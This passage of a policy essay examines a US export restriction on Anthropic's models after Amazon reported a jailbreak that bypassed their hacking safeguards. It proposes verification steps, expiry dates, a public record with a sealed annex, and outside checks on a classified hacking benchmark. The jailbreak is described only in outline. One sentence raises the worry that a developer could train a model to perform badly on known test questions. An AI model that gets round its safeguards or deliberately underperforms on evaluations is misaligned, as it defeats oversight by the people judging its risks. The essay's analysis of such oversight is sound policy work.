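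Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks ordinary programming more often. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected the company's first fixes.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials. DW reports, from a letter seen by Reuters, that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers consider both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they thought that of the old ones, it is harder to see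 why the models had to go offline, but CAISI has not published its view.

### What a quick check could have settled

Part of the dispute over the jailbreak was about facts that a small team outside Amazon could have tested over a weekend. The team could have repeated the bypass, tried it on a few harder hacking tasks, and given the original tasks to other models already on sale.

Anthropic later ran that last comparison and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Amazon's report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tried could produce that demonstration, including small ones and a Chinese one. Anthropic had a strong interest in getting this result, but a government team could have checked it in a day or so.

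Some invented numbers show how much such a comparison is worth. Suppose officials start with a 20% probability that the bypass gives attackers a serious new ability. If it does, weaker models will match the result only 10% of the time. If it doesn't, they will match it 90% of the time. After a match, the probability is:

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 2.7%

If the weaker models fail, it rises to 69%.

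Suppose each day offline costs users and the company $20 million, and averts $500 million of expected harm if the bypass is dangerous. Keeping the model offline is then justified if the probability that the bypass is dangerous is above 4% ($20 million ÷ $500 million). On these numbers, it would have been right to take Fable 5 offline on Friday, when the probability was 20%, and to restore it on Monday, when it was 2.7%.

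The same tests could not have shown whether an undiscovered, much broader bypass existed, or whether a Chinese group had used Mythos. Answering the second question required access logs. But officials would at least have known which concerns remained.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points: how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task they work on, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily someone could learn the technique. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. All four are sensible to test in the first days, and an agency could adopt them now. The companies should not also decide which score justifies a shutdown, because their own products would be at stake.

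### A procedure for urgent findings

An agency could handle the next warning in five steps. Each has a cost in an emergency.

1. **Write a one-page statement of the evidence.** It should name the claim, who made it, what interest they have, what officials have seen for themselves and what they are assuming. The objection is that writing takes time and the page may leak or turn up in a lawsuit. But officials had about a day between Jassy's call and the letter, and a page takes an hour. US courts normally judge a decision on the reasons the agency gave when it acted, a rule that goes back to *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), so reasons composed later may not count anyway.

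2. **Get a second source or repeat the test.** The second source has to be independent. Officials spoke of six companies, while Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak, so someone needed to ask whether the other five had found it themselves or only read Amazon's report. Testing leaves people exposed if the model stays online, and every extra tester is another person who knows the technique. A short pause deals with the first problem, and using a few testers with security clearances limits the second.

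3. **Choose the narrowest measure that would work.** For Fable 5, the options included sending all security-related requests to a weaker model and limiting the model to vetted users. A narrow measure can fail if attackers find a variation, and it may take time to build. The new filter took Anthropic about two weeks. A company that won't cooperate may also leave the government with only a blunt tool, so officials may reasonably start with a shutdown and narrow it within days.

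4. **Set an expiry date.** The June letter applied "until further notice". An order that lapses after, say, seven days unless someone renews it in writing forces officials to look at the evidence again. The danger is that a company will stall until the order runs out. The agency can prevent this by stopping the clock while it waits for data that the company has refused to supply.

5. **Hold a full review afterwards, even if the restriction has ended.** People who did not make the decision should examine whether the evidence supported it. By then staff will be busy with something else, and nobody enjoys documenting a mistake. The agency should therefore name the reviewers and fix the date in the original order.

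Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress have already asked many of the questions such a review should answer. On 18 June, Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the finding and the technical evaluations, and asked who had prepared the evaluations. It also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, when officials first raised their concern with the developer, what would lift the restriction and who would decide.

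Kessler told the House committee that no review by other departments was required, because the department had sent a private notice and was not deciding a licence application. He may be right about the law, but the exemption is a poor fit for a decision that withdrew a product from users worldwide. Experts from a second department might have asked for the comparison with other models.

### A secret threshold for AI models

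Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a calmer way to judge models' hacking abilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several agencies to create a classified benchmark and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

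Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing. Strictly speaking, the June restrictions did not contradict this, because the Commerce Department relied on other laws. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, agencies had finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline.

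The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and that dangerous models could escape review if developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow. But developers have a strong reason to take part. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the order's process. Because of that threat, a secret threshold can affect a company almost as much as a licensing rule.

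The questions are secret for a good reason, since a company that knew them could train a model to do badly on them. But outsiders cannot tell whether the benchmark measures what attackers do or produces consistent results when repeated.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The order is a little less clear. Several agencies develop the benchmark together, and the director makes "such a determination" after consulting others. That phrase could refer to the threshold, to individual models or to both.

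Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If the anonymous accounts of the events in June are accurate, the same agency then checked Amazon's findings and later helped decide whether Anthropic's fixes were good enough. Its staff may have judged each question fairly, but an agency that already wants a restriction should not be the only check on the evidence for it.

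The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they take no money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that this would add time and cost. Another weakness is that the centres are funded by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be much less independent of the government than of the companies. A second team chosen by the Commerce Department, running the benchmark without seeing the NSA's results, would be a better check.

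CAISI, which Kessler named as the home of the government's risk assessments, would be the obvious choice, but it may not be able to show the public what it finds. Transformer reports in a single sentence, without naming a source, that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June.

Informal requests leave even less of a record. On 26 June another developer said it was releasing new models only to a small group at first because the government had asked it to. The government issued no order that a court could examine and stated no finding that anyone could dispute.

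### What the record should hold

An agency can protect secrets and still leave a record that someone else can check. The record needs five parts.

| Part | What it holds | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | The finding, its probability, the agency's confidence, the kinds of evidence, the measure and its expiry date | Everyone |
| Sealed annex | Full reports, transcripts, test settings and the names of confidential sources | Cleared reviewers, courts and congressional committees |
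| Reasons for redaction | For each gap, its general subject, why it is secret, who asked for secrecy and when the agency will reconsider | Everyone, unless an entry would itself reveal the secret |
| Dissent | Which agencies or experts disagreed, why, and what they would have done | Everyone in outline, with details in the annex |
| Triggers for revision | The results, events or dates that will reopen the finding | Everyone |

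For an urgent finding about a jailbreak, the public summary could be as short as this invented example:

> A company that has invested in the developer and also competes with it reported a way around the model's safeguards against hacking. One government team has repeated the result. The agency puts the chance that attackers would gain a serious new ability at about 20%, with low confidence because nobody has yet compared the model with others on sale. Security-related use is suspended for seven days, or until the comparison shows that other models can do the same.

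Nothing in it would help an attacker, and it tells the developer exactly which test to run.

Dissent can easily go unrecorded in an emergency. According to the Washington Post story, officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA wanted to go ahead with export controls, while others in the administration warned against such a drastic step. A later reviewer would want to read any reasons they gave. Officials may be less frank if they expect publication, so the summary can identify them by agency and leave their names in the annex.

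Whoever redacts material should also record whose interest the redaction serves. If the log lists both a working attack method and the number of test runs under "security", nobody can challenge the redaction of the number without seeming to demand the attack method.

### When disclosure outweighs trade secrets

Two EU rulings on glyphosate show how a court can decide between disclosure and a company's secrets. Anthony Tweedale, a campaigner, asked the EU's food safety agency, EFSA, for two studies it had used to set glyphosate's acceptable daily intake. Four members of the European Parliament, including Heidi Hautala, asked for the methods, results and discussion sections of unpublished cancer studies. EFSA refused to give them everything they asked for, mainly because disclosure could harm the commercial interests of the companies that owned the studies.

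The General Court annulled both refusals on 7 March 2019. EU law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosure when information relates to emissions into the environment, so commercial harm is not a sufficient reason to refuse. EFSA argued that the studies were not about emissions. The court replied that normal use of glyphosate releases it into the environment, and that the public has a right to information about the effects of emissions as well as their quantity.

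Companies can fairly object that a rival might use studies they paid for, but it is often possible to let people read a document without letting them profit from it. EU pesticide law deals with much of the problem by barring competitors, for a limited period, from relying on a company's protected studies.

The rulings would not directly help someone seeking an AI company's test results, because a hacking test has nothing to do with emissions. Officials would have to weigh the company's interests against the public's in each case, which is slow and easy to get wrong under pressure. Legislators could instead list facts that companies can never withhold on commercial grounds, such as the number of test runs, the error rates and the safeguards in place. They would still need an exception for details that could help someone carry out an attack.

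### Reopen the finding when the facts change

An urgent finding is more likely than most to be wrong, so the agency should decide in advance which events will reopen it. For a jailbreak, these might be a failed attempt to repeat it, a comparison showing that other models can do the same, a new filter that passes an independent test, or a confirmed attack. A confirmed attack could lead to a stricter measure. A change to the model should also reopen the finding.

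Companies and users cannot plan around an order that changes every week. An agency can reduce how often it revises an order by requiring a minimum change in its estimate. For instance, it might revise only if new evidence would move the estimate across the threshold for action.

When an agency revises a finding, it should keep the old one and explain what changed. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. The agency needs a fuller explanation if its new factual findings contradict the earlier ones. Lutnick's notice of 30 June would be a weak model. In it, he withdrew the controls because of the risks the models "now" presented, without stating what the risks had been on 12 June or how much they had fallen. The next official who gets a call about a jailbreak can't tell from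 the notice whether the shutdown averted an attack or kept a safe product offline for nearly three weeks.
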